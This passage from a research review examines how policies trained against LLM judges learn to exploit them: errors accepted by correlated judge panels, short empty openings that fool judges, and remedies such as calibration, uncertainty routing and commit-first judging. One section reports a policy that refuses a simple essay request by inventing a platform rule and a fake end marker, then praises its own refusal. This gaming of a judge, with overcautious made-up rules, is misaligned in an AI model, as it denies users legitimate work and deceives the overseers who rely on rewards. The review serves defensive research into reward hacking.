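Another of Wang's examples follows one problem through training. Willowdale has 2,000 people, Roseville has 500 fewer than three times as many, and Sun City has 1,000 more than twice as many as Roseville, so the correct answer for Sun City is 12,000. Before training, the smaller policy answered 7,000 and 14,500 in two samples. The 3B Qwen judge scored these 0.15 and 0.32, on either side of its acceptance threshold of 0.24. At step 22 the policy answered 1,550, which is smaller than Willowdale's population,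 and the judge scored it 0.68. A slight change to the judge's prompt could plausibly reverse a verdict at 0.32 but would be less likely to at 0.68. Wang picked this example by hand, so it doesn't show how common such shifts are. But the reward was the score itself, not the yes-or-no verdict, so the policy's reward kept increasing as the scores of its wrong answers rose further above the threshold.

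Wang had an AI agent sort 220 wrong answers that the judges had accepted by their first error. That error was a flawed plan (such as a missing step) in 127 answers, a wrong calculation in 54, and a misread quantity in 28. The accepted wrong answers were generally shorter than the rejected ones, so padding doesn't explain the judges' mistakes. Zhou likewise found that the wrong answers accepted after self-play on GSM8K were shorter on average than those accepted before it. The later answers were cleanly structured but had faulty arithmetic.

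A policy can also find much cruder errors in a judge. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy stopped solving problems. Its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens of introductory phrasing, and a judge with 72 billion parameters kept rewarding them. The judge was given the reference answer and only had to check whether the response matched it. The researchers tried similar empty openings on a range of judges. Many accepted them, and one open model did so on up to 95% of problems in one test set. The judges ran at temperature zero, so repeating the same call would seldom have produced a different verdict.

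Zhao and colleagues also tested a remedy that resembles an inconsistency flag. They had the judge write out its reasoning, sampled five verdicts and took the majority. On a set of factual and commonsense questions, this cut the 72B judge's average false-accept rate from 51.4% to 5.3%. On GSM8K it raised the rate from 87.6% to 95.5%. The increase on GSM8K doesn't prove that the errors were stable. If the judge accepted every one of these responses with probability 0.82, a majority of five would accept about 95.5% of them, yet the five verdicts would be split 63% of the time. A rule that flags any disagreement among the five verdicts could therefore have caught most of the errors that the majority vote accepted. The published rates don't show how often the verdicts were split.

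### Judges that reason before they score

Writing, advice and most other everyday uses of a language model have no answer key. For such tasks, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as a gold judge. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning before scoring. The researchers then trained policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against the small judges for up to 1,200 steps and used the gold judge to grade the results.

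Policies trained against judges that scored immediately showed the familiar overoptimization curve. Most eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their gold score rose and then fell. With a larger judge, the gold score peaked higher and fell later, but it fell even with the 14B judge. It also fell with a KL penalty, so the lack of a penalty in Wang's runs probably doesn't fully explain their results.

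Policies trained against the reasoning judges also approached the maximum score, but this time the gold score kept rising too, slowly at first and then quickly after about 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues read the responses of one of these policies, a Llama model, and found that it had learned to refuse. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform rules forbade writing essays. It then wrote a fake marker for the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct, and made up a rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The policy used this strategy consistently in the 100 examples that the researchers inspected. The gold judge still gave these responses high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to describe the trick.

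How well a judge agreed with the gold judge on ordinary responses gave little warning of any of this. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, these were the figures for four of the judges:

| Judge | Agreement on ordinary responses | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score, with written criteria for each task | 89.7 | fell |
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | fell |
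| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | kept rising |

Of the four judges, only the one with the lowest agreement produced policies that kept improving on the gold judge's scores. Copying the gold judge's reasoning seems to have been decisive. One possible explanation is that the small judge also copied the gold judge's weaknesses, so policies that learned to exploit them could fool both judges.

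These runs offer the best evidence here that a judge which samples its reasoning can repeat an error almost every time. After writing its reasoning, the judge assigns a probability to each score from 0 to 9, and the reward is the average of the scores weighted by those probabilities. The reasoning differs from call to call, so the verdict could differ too. But Liu and colleagues report that all these policies eventually received almost the highest possible reward, which leaves little room for low scores. If the average reward were 8.9, for example, at most 2% of calls could give a score of 4 or less, because each of those scores is at least 5 points below the maximum and the average is only 0.1 below it. The Llama policy's responses were mostly refusals of reasonable requests, yet checking for large differences between scores would have flagged very few of them. The researchers didn't run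 that test, and the evidence that the refusals were bad comes from their own reading, since the gold judge mistakenly rated them highly.

### From false-accept rates to an inconsistency flag

Whether a false-accept rate says anything about repeated calls depends on how the judge produces its verdict, and this varies between the experiments:

| Experiment | How the judge reaches a verdict | Can an identical call change it? |
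|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Writes a score and a short explanation, with a cut-off at 0.5 | Not known, because the sampling temperature is not stated |
| Wang | Compares the strength of "Yes" and "No" as the next word, with a fixed threshold | No |
| Liu and colleagues, immediate score | Averages the possible scores by their probabilities | No |
| Liu and colleagues, reasoning | Samples its reasoning, then averages the possible scores | Yes |
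| Zhao and colleagues, main tests | Writes yes or no at temperature zero | Rarely |

For Wang's judges, a flag based on identical calls would have caught none of the errors before or after training. Since the flag never worked, the steep rise in false accepts cannot show that it got worse, though the rise still matters to anyone who uses such a judge.

Zhou's judge is the interesting case. If it sampled its verdicts, the limits derived earlier apply. Two calls can disagree on a wrong answer at most 45% of the time before self-play and at most 17% afterwards. The same reasoning gives limits for a flag that uses five independent calls and marks any disagreement:

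| | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| False accepts that the flag could catch | 0% to 82% | 0% to 33% |
| Wrong answers accepted on all five calls | 12% to 65% | 61% to 91% |
| Share of unanimously accepted answers that are wrong | 31% to 75% | 71% to 81% |

One end of each range assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept every wrong answer, and the other end assumes that it never changes its verdict on a given answer. The ranges therefore hold even if Zhou's judge was deterministic.

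After self-play in this run, the judge's inconsistency would fail to flag most wrong answers, however the judge's errors are distributed. At least 61% of wrong answers would pass five calls in a row. Since about 80% of all answers were wrong, nearly half of everything the policy wrote would be wrong and unanimously accepted. Of the answers accepted unanimously, at least 71% would be wrong.

It is less certain that training made the flag worse. Flag recall may have fallen from 82% to 33%, but it could also have been close to zero throughout. The false-accept rates even allow for a rise, if the judge always repeated its verdicts on the original wrong answers but varied them on the new ones. A rise would be surprising, because judges mostly repeat their verdicts on ordinary responses and training favours the errors they repeat.

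The limits are much looser for less severe cases. In the three Gemma runs that went wrong, the judge accepted 75% to 82% of wrong answers after training. If that judge sampled its verdicts, five calls could have caught anywhere from none of the false accepts to a maximum of 55% to 68%, depending on the run.

None of the papers cited here reports how often a judge reverses its verdict when called again on the same wrong answer, both before and after the policy is trained, though that measurement would settle the question. For Wang's judges, it could be calculated without repeated calls. If *G* is the judge's logit for "Yes" minus its logit for "No", before any rescaling, a judge that sampled between the two words would say "Yes" with probability *a* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*G*)). The rate of disagreement follows from this acceptance probability. The scores quoted above, such as 0.82, are not values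 of *a*, because Wang rescaled them to match how often answers were correct.

How far the existing numbers apply to larger systems is also uncertain. The three 2026 papers are preprints. Wang's policies have at most 1.5 billion parameters and Zhou's at most 14 billion, and both papers mainly use grade-school mathematics problems that current frontier models solve easily. A stronger judge would probably detect that 5, 8 and 28 don't add up to 31, and Wang's comparisons within model families suggest that better judges are harder to fool. But in Liu and colleagues' experiment, an 8-billion-parameter policy learned to fool a 120-billion-parameter gold judge even though it never trained against that judge directly.

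## Whether other judges disagree with the errors training produces

If a judge accepts a trained policy's mistakes on nearly every call, asking it again won't expose them, but a different judge might. A developer could keep a second model out of the training loop and flag every response that the training judge accepts and the second model rejects. The flag's recall depends on how often the second model also accepts the mistakes that the training judge rewards.

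### The same answers, judged by other models

Zhou took the answers that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy wrote before and after self-play and had four models from outside the training loop judge them. In one run, on the full GSM8K test set, the judges accepted these shares:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Correct answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 96.4% → 96.5% |
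| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 75.0% → 65.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 97.1% → 96.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 94.5% → 93.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 94.6% → 93.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 43.8% → 55.2% | 74.9% → 63.8% |

After self-play, the other four models all accepted more of the policy's wrong answers, even though it had never trained against them. The increase ranged from 9 percentage points for Llama to 25 for Qwen3-8B. These figures come from the mildest of three runs. Averaged over all three, the unanimous panel accepted 65% of wrong answers after self-play.

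Self-play training against one judge added 255 wrong answers that all three panel members accepted. In 117 of those cases, no member had accepted any answer before training.

The published rates also show how well a dissent flag would have worked. Suppose the flag marks an answer that the training judge accepts when Llama or Gemma rejects it:

| | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
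| False accepts that the flag marks (recall) | 33% | 39% |
| Accepted correct answers that it marks | 22% | 34% |
| Error rate among flagged answers | 79% | 81% |
| Error rate among unflagged answers | 69% | 77% |

Recall didn't fall in this run, and the three-run average after self-play was roughly 30%, close to where it started. But recall alone doesn't show that the flag lost most of its value as a guide to which answers to trust. Before self-play, a flagged answer was 10 percentage points more likely to be wrong than an unflagged one, and afterwards it was only 4 points more likely.

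Most of the disagreement came from Llama, which also rejected about a third of the correct answers. A strict judge will often disagree with a lenient one, whether or not it is more accurate. Zhou found an extreme case on the LiveCodeBench programming problems, where Llama with a strict prompt accepted none of the wrong programs and only 10% of the correct ones. A more balanced prompt raised these figures to 92% and 97%. The strict prompt would have made Llama flag every false accept, but also at least nine in ten of the correct programs.

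Qwen3-14B made a more selective second judge on GSM8K. After self-play, it rejected between 15% and 26% of the wrong answers that the training judge accepted, but only 4% to 7% of the correct ones. These are ranges because the published rates don't show how much the two judges' rejections overlap. Flagging the answers it rejected would have missed about three-quarters or more of the errors the training judge accepted, though a flagged answer would very probably have been wrong.

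The same comparison with a Gemma policy showed a clearer loss in the second judge's ability to catch errors. Zhou had Qwen3-4B judge the answers of Gemma-3-12B, which was trained on its own verdicts. In two of the runs that went wrong, Qwen's false-accept rate rose from 35% to 62% and 64%. In a run where Gemma's own false-accept rate hadn't risen, Qwen's stayed about the same, at 31%. The share of wrong answers that both models accepted rose from 32% before training to 54% and 61% in the two bad runs. Qwen would therefore have flagged about 41% of Gemma's false accepts before training and a little over a quarter afterwards.

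### Why voting rules share the weakness

Zhou explains the pattern with a simple model in which wrong answers vary in plausibility and each judge is more likely to accept the more plausible ones. Apart from that, the judges err independently.

Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look plausible, and each of two judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 30% of the rest. Each judge has a false-accept rate of 60%. If their errors were independent, both would accept 36% of wrong answers. Instead, both accept 45%, because they tend to accept the same ones. If training then makes all of the policy's wrong answers plausible, both judges accept 81%.

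Adding judges or changing the voting rule doesn't get around this. Zhou proves that, under the model, more plausible answers never have a lower chance of passing if an extra vote to accept can't turn an acceptance into a rejection. If the rule also accepts any answer that all the judges accept, it almost always passes answers that each judge almost always accepts. The result covers majority votes, unanimity and weighted votes with positive weights. When three judges each accept a wrong answer with probability 0.95, a majority passes it 99% of the time and a unanimous panel 86% of the time. At 0.99, even the unanimous panel passes it 97% of the time.

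Flagging an answer when any judge rejects it has the same limit, because trusting only unflagged answers means requiring every judge to accept them. A rule that caught wrong answers accepted by every judge would have to treat full agreement as a warning sign, and it would then reject most correct answers too.

After self-play, the three judges' acceptances of wrong answers were correlated, with coefficients of 0.29 to 0.38 for the three pairs. The panel unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers (55%), while independent judges with the same individual acceptance rates would have accepted about 497 (47%). Before self-play, the panel accepted 44%, and independent judges would have accepted 24%. Most of the panel's shortfall from an ideal one after self-play came from the higher rate at which each judge accepted the policy's mistakes, rather than from the correlation between judges.

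Two judges chosen for a panel because their measured errors on ordinary responses are nearly independent may still both wrongly accept what the trained policy writes.

The model is a simplification. If every judge responded in much the same way to a single scale of plausibility, Llama's false-accept rate should have climbed about as steeply as Gemma's, but it didn't. A panel can also do better than the model allows if one member judges by something other than how plausible the answer looks. Afrin and Shihab's result on shared errors supports a similar conclusion, since it requires evidence from outside the scores.

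### Training against the whole panel

A developer might respond by using the panel of three judges as the reward. Zhou tried this with the strictest rule, which requires all three judges to approve an answer. Over three runs, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while the policy's accuracy stayed the same. Before training, the panel accepted correct answers 36 percentage points more often than wrong ones, but afterward the difference was only 6 points.

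Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, did no better. Its false-accept rate rose from 56% to 85%. Since it then rejected only 15% of wrong answers, it could have flagged at most a fifth of the errors that the panel accepted. Its false-accept rate ended at 77% in the single-judge run described above, but the two rates aren't strictly comparable because that run used the full test set and this one used a subset of 128 questions. Qwen3-14B comes from the same family as the policy and one of the panel's members, so an unrelated judge might have rejected more.

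Rewarding an answer only when all three judges accept it has much the same effect as the disagreement penalty for reward-model ensembles. Mistakes that only one or two judges accept earn no reward, but mistakes that all three accept still do.

### Errors that fool one judge and not another

Wang's transfer test gives a more hopeful result. Llama-3.2-3B, without further training, scored wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges during training. The test measured how far Llama's false-accept rate moved from its starting value towards 100%, on a scale from 0 (no transfer) to 1 (Llama accepts every wrong answer).

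For errors learned against the weakest judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this measure was 0.05 with the smaller policy and −0.18 with the larger one. The negative value means Llama accepted these errors less often than the larger policy's ordinary mistakes. For errors learned against the 3B and 7B Qwen judges, the values ranged from 0.07 to 0.36. The values for the 7B judge are somewhat too high because they include correct answers that were misread during scoring against the answer key, and Llama was right to accept those answers.

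If Wang used Llama's usual starting rates, these numbers can be converted into flag recall. Llama would have accepted 46% to 48% of the errors that fooled the weakest judge and flagged the rest, slightly more than half. For the two stronger judges, it would have flagged between 30% and 51%. The usual acceptance threshold in these experiments accepts 80% of correct answers before training and so flags 20% of them. A flag that marks half of the errors is therefore informative, though far from complete.

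It is unclear why the weakest judge's errors transfer least. By the end of training, that judge accepted about 99% of wrong answers, so the policy could be rewarded without writing answers that would convince a more careful judge. A stronger judge rejects the cruder mistakes, and the errors it still accepts may look right to other judges too. But Wang sorted 40 accepted errors for each judge, and the results don't directly support this explanation. Wrong calculations made up 10 of the errors for the weakest judge, 12 for the 3B judge and 9 for the 7B judge.

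The two sets of results look less contradictory with Zhou's figures on the same scale. The transfer to Llama-3.1-8B is 0.17, well within the range that Wang found for the stronger judges. The transfer is much larger for Qwen3-14B (0.46), Qwen3-8B (0.60) and Gemma (0.65). A Llama model was fairly resistant to the errors in both experiments, and a developer who had chosen Gemma as the second judge would have learned much less from its disagreement. The developer could not have used either paper to tell in advance which model to choose.

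Errors that fool only one judge may also be less likely to appear on new questions. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". A judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained against it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on the training questions, but only 3 points more often on new questions.

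A second judge would have caught many of the errors on questions the policy had trained on. The policy had mostly memorized particular wrong answers to particular questions, which were no use on new ones. Yue and Vance estimate that 9% of the effect carried over to new questions for wrong answers that one judge favoured, compared with 26% for those that every judge tended to accept. They attribute half to two-thirds of the part shared across judges to the form of the answer and the kind of question. So the errors that spread beyond the training set were more often ones that a panel of judges would agree on.

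Short factual answers are a special case, however, because a wrong answer such as the wrong capital city works for only one question. A model can write tidy solutions with a missing step for thousands of questions. On mathematics problems, both Zhou and Wang found that judges accepted more answers on problems the policies hadn't trained on. Yue and Vance also used a fairly strong KL penalty. In one run without the penalty, a model answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence because its judge accepted it.

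### A doubt that five judges share

Judges also reject correct answers, and a policy can learn from those mistakes too. The judges Yue and Vance tested return a probability that an answer is correct. At the usual threshold of 50%, they accepted so many answers that the policy gained little by answering "I don't know". Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold. In the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

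At that setting, one judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia. After training, Llama-3.1-8B refused to answer 98% of the questions about such capitals that it had previously got right, although none of these questions had appeared in training. It still named the capitals of present-day countries. It hadn't forgotten the capitals of former states, since it gave the right answer to 94% of the refused questions when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

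To check the cause, Yue and Vance copied a judge's verdicts and changed only those on the 12 answers. With a more lenient threshold, Llama refused 5% of the unseen former-state capitals when the copy accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them.

Using a jury of five judges made almost no difference, even though the jury was better overall than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. The jury decided by majority at the same strictness and rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers. The two models trained on its verdicts refused to give 85% and 95% of the capitals of former states that they knew. In a comparison of four judges on this dataset, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases.

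These are false rejections, so they don't show how well a panel catches wrong answers that a judge accepts. They do show damage that a flag on accepted answers can't detect, because the trained model says "I don't know" and there is no wrong answer for a second judge to reject. Comparing judges could reveal the problem only earlier, in their verdicts on correct training answers, and only where those verdicts differ.

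In 43 of 44 pairs of judges, when one judge rejected a correct answer that the other accepted, the policy trained against the first judge was more likely to refuse that answer on new questions. A developer who compared two judges' rejections before training could have predicted some of these refusals, but not those in a category of correct answers that both judges tend to reject.

### What agreement in a larger panel is worth

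Nine judges give more chances for dissent than three, but fewer than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Each model judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The gold label for each of the 1,000 sentence pairs was the most common label among 100 people.

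The nine judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39. Under the formula for correlated judges given earlier, the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31), and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

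Choosing judges from different companies didn't make their errors independent. A panel with one judge from each of the seven families was worth only 1.93 independent votes, and the three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different families. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike. Kohli also tried three more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, two of which used the gold labels to set the weights. None of the methods that worked consistently closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

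Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label.

Disagreement can be a useful flag even when the number of effective votes is low. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. On the other 681 items, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. Flagging every item with any dissent would therefore have caught about 90% of the majority's errors, but it would have flagged two-thirds of all items. Nobody had optimized these items against any judge, so the 90% figure isn't evidence about responses from a policy that has learned what judges accept, and Kohli doesn't claim that it is.

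On the present evidence, a panel can flag an error that exploits a peculiarity of the training judge, provided that at least one capable member was not used to compute the reward. The best examples are the errors that Wang's policies learned against the weakest judge and the wrong answers that Yue and Vance's models memorized. The panel can't flag a mistake that all its members judge correct, and in Zhou's experiments such mistakes made up more than half of the wrong answers after training. Adding more judges of the same kind would reduce that share only slowly. Reducing it substantially would take a judge that reaches its verdict in a different way.

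## Where inconsistency still carries information

Uncertainty in a judge's verdicts can stay informative while a policy trains. If a response won a best-of-N selection because the judge happened to score it too high, a second call will often reveal the error. Judges whose confidence stays accurate as the policy changes are more useful to a developer, as are judges that can reach a second verdict on the same response by a different procedure. Several recent experiments optimized against such judges, and in some of them the judge remained reliable.

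### A reward with calibrated probabilities

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a policy against a judge that returns a probability instead of a verdict. Their company, FuturixAI, built the judge from a 27-billion-parameter language model. A trained final layer assigns a probability to each named option, here "correct" and "incorrect" for the final answer to a mathematics problem. The judge is deterministic, so low confidence would have to flag its errors instead of disagreement between repeated calls.

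Two adjustments turn the output into a reward. The judge sees the options in both orders, and the program averages the two probabilities to cancel any preference for the first option. It then applies a correction with two fitted constants. If *p* is the averaged probability and L = log(p / (1 − p)):

reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.036 × L − 0.556)))

A probability of 0.80 becomes a reward of 0.71. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted the constants on 1,024 labelled answers by four other models and left them unchanged during training. The experiment therefore tests whether a calibration fitted on ordinary responses still holds for the policy's own responses.

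The 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained on 25,600 solutions, 256 at each of 100 steps. The researchers checked the solutions against an answer key, but the results did not affect the reward. To measure calibration error, they sorted the scores into ten equal ranges, found the gap between the mean score and the share of correct solutions in each range, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by its range's number of solutions. The calibration error was 0.074. In a separate run, the judge was the same 27-billion-parameter model without the special training, and its scores came from the probabilities it gave to the option letters as its next word. With the same two adjustments, its calibration error was 0.141.

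The average reward stayed below the policy's accuracy, by 4 to 6 percentage points with the calibrated judge and 9 to 13 points with the other judge. If the policy had learned to fool either judge on a large scale, the average reward would have climbed above accuracy. Training with the calibrated judge raised accuracy on held-out problems from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training with the answer key and 72.8% for training with a random reward.

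Good calibration would make a confidence flag easy to use. If a judge is perfectly calibrated, answers that score 0.9 or higher are wrong at most 10% of the time, whatever training has done to the mix of responses. An average calibration error of 0.074 doesn't guarantee this, because the error could be larger among the highest scores.

The experiment also doesn't show that calibration protected the judge, since the policy didn't fool the less calibrated judge either. Both judges were much larger than the policy, and their strength may explain the result, as stronger judges also held up better in Wang's runs. The two trained policies differed in accuracy by 1.3 points, which was within the noise.

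The training method may have helped too. Unlike the GRPO calculation described earlier, it doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight solutions to a problem are wrong, and the judge gives seven of them 0.02 and the last 0.10. With the division, the last solution gets an advantage of +2.65, as much as the only correct solution in a group could get. Without it, the advantage is +0.07. Small differences between answers that the judge scores near zero then have little influence on the policy, so training pushes it less towards the judge's errors.

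The judge was poorly calibrated on problems beyond its knowledge. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another policy for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly got wrong, with a reward that also gave partial credit for sound early steps. The judge gave the answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. Still, it judged only 9% to 10% of wrong answers correct throughout training, far below the rates Wang's judges reached.

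Programming was a clearer failure. In one set of ordinary programs, 26% of those that scored above 0.9 before the correction were wrong. The researchers attributed this to the judge reading the code without running it. Correcting the scores with 100 labelled programs lowered the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. Like probes of a judge's internal state, a calibrated score can cast doubt on a verdict that never changes, but flagging only scores below 0.9 would have missed all of these confident errors.

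### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A developer can also act on uncertainty while the policy trains. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, used a cheap reward model for most comparisons and called DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, for the rest. Their reward model reads two responses to the same prompt and predicts how much better one is than the other. It also produces an uncertainty score:

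u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ)

Here φ is a list of numbers that represents the pair inside the model, λ is a constant, and Σ is a matrix computed from the training data. The score is close to 1 for pairs that resemble the training data and grows for unfamiliar ones. A familiar pair can still be hard to decide, but a stronger judge would add little there, so the system ignores that kind of uncertainty.

If *u* is below a threshold, the method uses the reward model's prediction. If *u* is above the threshold, DeepSeek-R1 compares the responses, and its verdict counts as a difference of +2, 0 or −2. Each response's advantage is its average difference from the other three responses to the prompt.

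Unlike disagreement within an ensemble, a measure of how unfamiliar an input is could rise even on an error that several reward models share. But it measures distance in the reward model's own representation, so it won't detect a difference that the model has learned not to represent.

Xu and colleagues first tested the router on RM-Bench, a set of comparisons in which style can mislead a reward model. In the hard subset, the style favours the worse response:

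| Who judges the pairs | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 68.0% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 for a random 44% of all pairs | 77.1% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 for the most uncertain 44% of all pairs | 81.9% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 for every pair | 88.1% | 78.9% |

Uncertainty was informative. With 44% of the calls, the router achieved 69% of the improvement from judging everything, compared with 45% for random choice.

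The same figures show that some confident errors went unflagged. With the router, 18.1% of verdicts were wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was wrong on only 11.9% of pairs when it judged them all. If it gave the same verdicts in both tests, it accounts for at most 11.9 of the 18.1 percentage points. The reward model made the other 6.2 or more, on pairs where its uncertainty was too low to trigger a call to DeepSeek-R1. At least a fifth of the reward model's original errors therefore went unflagged, and at least a quarter did on the hard pairs.

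During training, nothing corrects these errors. Suppose the reward model confidently rates a longer, worse response 1.5 points above a shorter one. The longer response gets that advantage every time, because the pair is never sent to DeepSeek-R1. If the reward model were uncertain, the pair would go to DeepSeek-R1, which would usually reverse the ranking. Training therefore favours confident errors, much as a penalty on disagreement favours errors that a whole ensemble shares.

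A threshold of 1.30 sent 44% of RM-Bench pairs to DeepSeek-R1 but only 9% of the pairs of policy responses seen in training. The policy's responses may have been familiar to the reward model, or it may have been confidently wrong about some of them. There were no gold labels during training to show which was the case.

Training with the router gave slightly better policies. On Arena-Hard, where another model compares responses with those of an older GPT-4, the win rate was 28.1% without the router and 28.9% to 29.8% with it. Sending random pairs instead produced 26.5% to 28.5%. These differences are small given confidence intervals of about two points either way. The policy made only one pass through about 19,500 prompts under a KL penalty, which may have been too little training for confident errors to spread.

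### Committing to an answer before judging

In both calibration and routing, the judge reads a finished response and estimates whether it is good. Zhou changed that procedure. In an earlier attempt, the Qwen3-4B judge was told to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if it was unsure, but after self-play it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers on a 128-question subset of GSM8K.

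Zhou then tried commit-first judging, which required the judge to write "My answer:" and its own solution's result before making any comparison. The judge could accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. Although the policy's answer remained visible in the prompt, the judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, and its own answer was correct 97% of the time. The judge had already been able to solve these problems, but when it didn't have to commit to its own answer first, seeing the policy's answer biased it towards agreement.

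In a stricter version, the judge solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer. On the full test set after self-play, this blind procedure accepted 1.0% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. The ordinary procedure, with the same model, accepted 90.6% of the wrong answers.

Those two verdicts on the same response are an inconsistency, and an unusually informative one. Suppose a developer flags every answer that the ordinary procedure accepts and the blind one rejects. Zhou used the two procedures separately and didn't test such a flag, but the published rates put limits on how it would perform:

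| After self-play | Any disagreement in five ordinary calls | Ordinary and blind verdicts disagree |
|---|---|---|
| False accepts that the flag marks | 0% to 33% | at least 98.9% |
| Error rate among unflagged accepted answers | 71% to 81% | at most 4% |

The second flag would also mark at most about 3% of the correct answers that the ordinary procedure accepted. None of the judges from other model families that re-scored these answers did nearly as well.

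Nearly all the benefit comes from the blind verdict, so a developer could use that as the reward. When Zhou did this, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers over three runs, each with two rounds of self-play. Accuracy stayed flat, as it had under the ordinary judge. It still makes sense to keep the blind verdict out of the reward and use it to check a sample when solving every training problem would take too much compute. This also keeps the policy from training against the check.

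Developers seem to use the ineffective version more than the effective one. Gozel (2026) examined 24 default judge configurations from eight widely used software frameworks in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*. None used commit-first judging, while nine had the judge solve the problem step by step with the candidate answer already in view.

### Why the judge's solving error sets a limit

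The low false-accept rate follows from a short argument. Let *c* be the correct answer to a problem, *x* the policy's wrong answer and *s* the judge's own answer. The judge accepts only if s = x. Since *x* is wrong, a match means that *s* is wrong too, so

P(accept | x is wrong) = P(s = x | x is wrong) ≤ P(s ≠ c | x is wrong)

This step needs only exact matching, but the next also needs independence. If the policy's answer can't influence *s*, the last term is the judge's error rate when it solves those problems alone. The false-accept rate therefore can't exceed that error rate, which was about 7% for Qwen3-4B. If the judge reads the policy's answer first, *s* can move towards *x*, and the last term could rise to 100%. The 71.9% rate under the instruction to recompute is about ten times the limit, which shows that the judge wasn't solving the problems independently.

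The actual rate can be much lower than the limit because two wrong answers also have to coincide:

false-accept rate = judge's solving error × chance that its wrong answer matches the policy's

The judge got 7% of problems wrong and had a false-accept rate of 1.0%, so about one in seven of its wrong answers matched the policy's. Training against this judge can't make the judge more likely to get a given problem wrong, but it can make the policy match more of the judge's wrong answers, since copying them earns more reward. If the policy copied all of them, the false-accept rate would reach 7%.

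The limit also depends on which problems the policy still gets wrong. Suppose the policy improves until it fails on only 10% of problems. If the 7% of problems that the judge gets wrong are all in that group, the judge's error rate there is 70%, and the limit on false accepts rises from 7% to 70%. A developer should therefore measure the judge's solving accuracy on the problems that the policy fails, because its overall accuracy can be misleadingly high.

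### When the judge can't solve the task

In Zhou's best-of-16 programming experiment, commitment made the weakest judge worse. The gap between the share of chosen programs that this 1.7-billion-parameter judge accepted and the share that passed the hidden tests grew from 58.8 to 63.7 percentage points. Most of the solutions it committed to were wrong. Commitment narrowed the 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 37.8 to 22.7 points, and a 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than that.

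The argument does not fully apply to programs, essays or advice, even when the judge is capable. Two correct programs rarely contain the same text, so the judge has to decide whether the policy's program does the same thing as its own, and it can get that wrong. An essay or a piece of advice has no single answer to match. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to criteria or executable tests instead, but didn't try it.

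Gozel tested a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8, on small Python tasks. Another model wrote eight programs per round for 12 rounds, and the two best programs from each round became the starting point for the next. Half of a program's score came from tests that the search could see and half from the judge. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests, and separately had the judge attempt each task three times. Two of the four tasks produced no such programs, because the writing model simply solved them. The other two went in opposite directions:

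| Task | High-scoring faulty programs out of 96, ordinary judge (two runs) | With commit-first judging (two runs) | Judge's own attempts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 | 1 of 3 |
| Read durations written as text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 | 0 of 3 |

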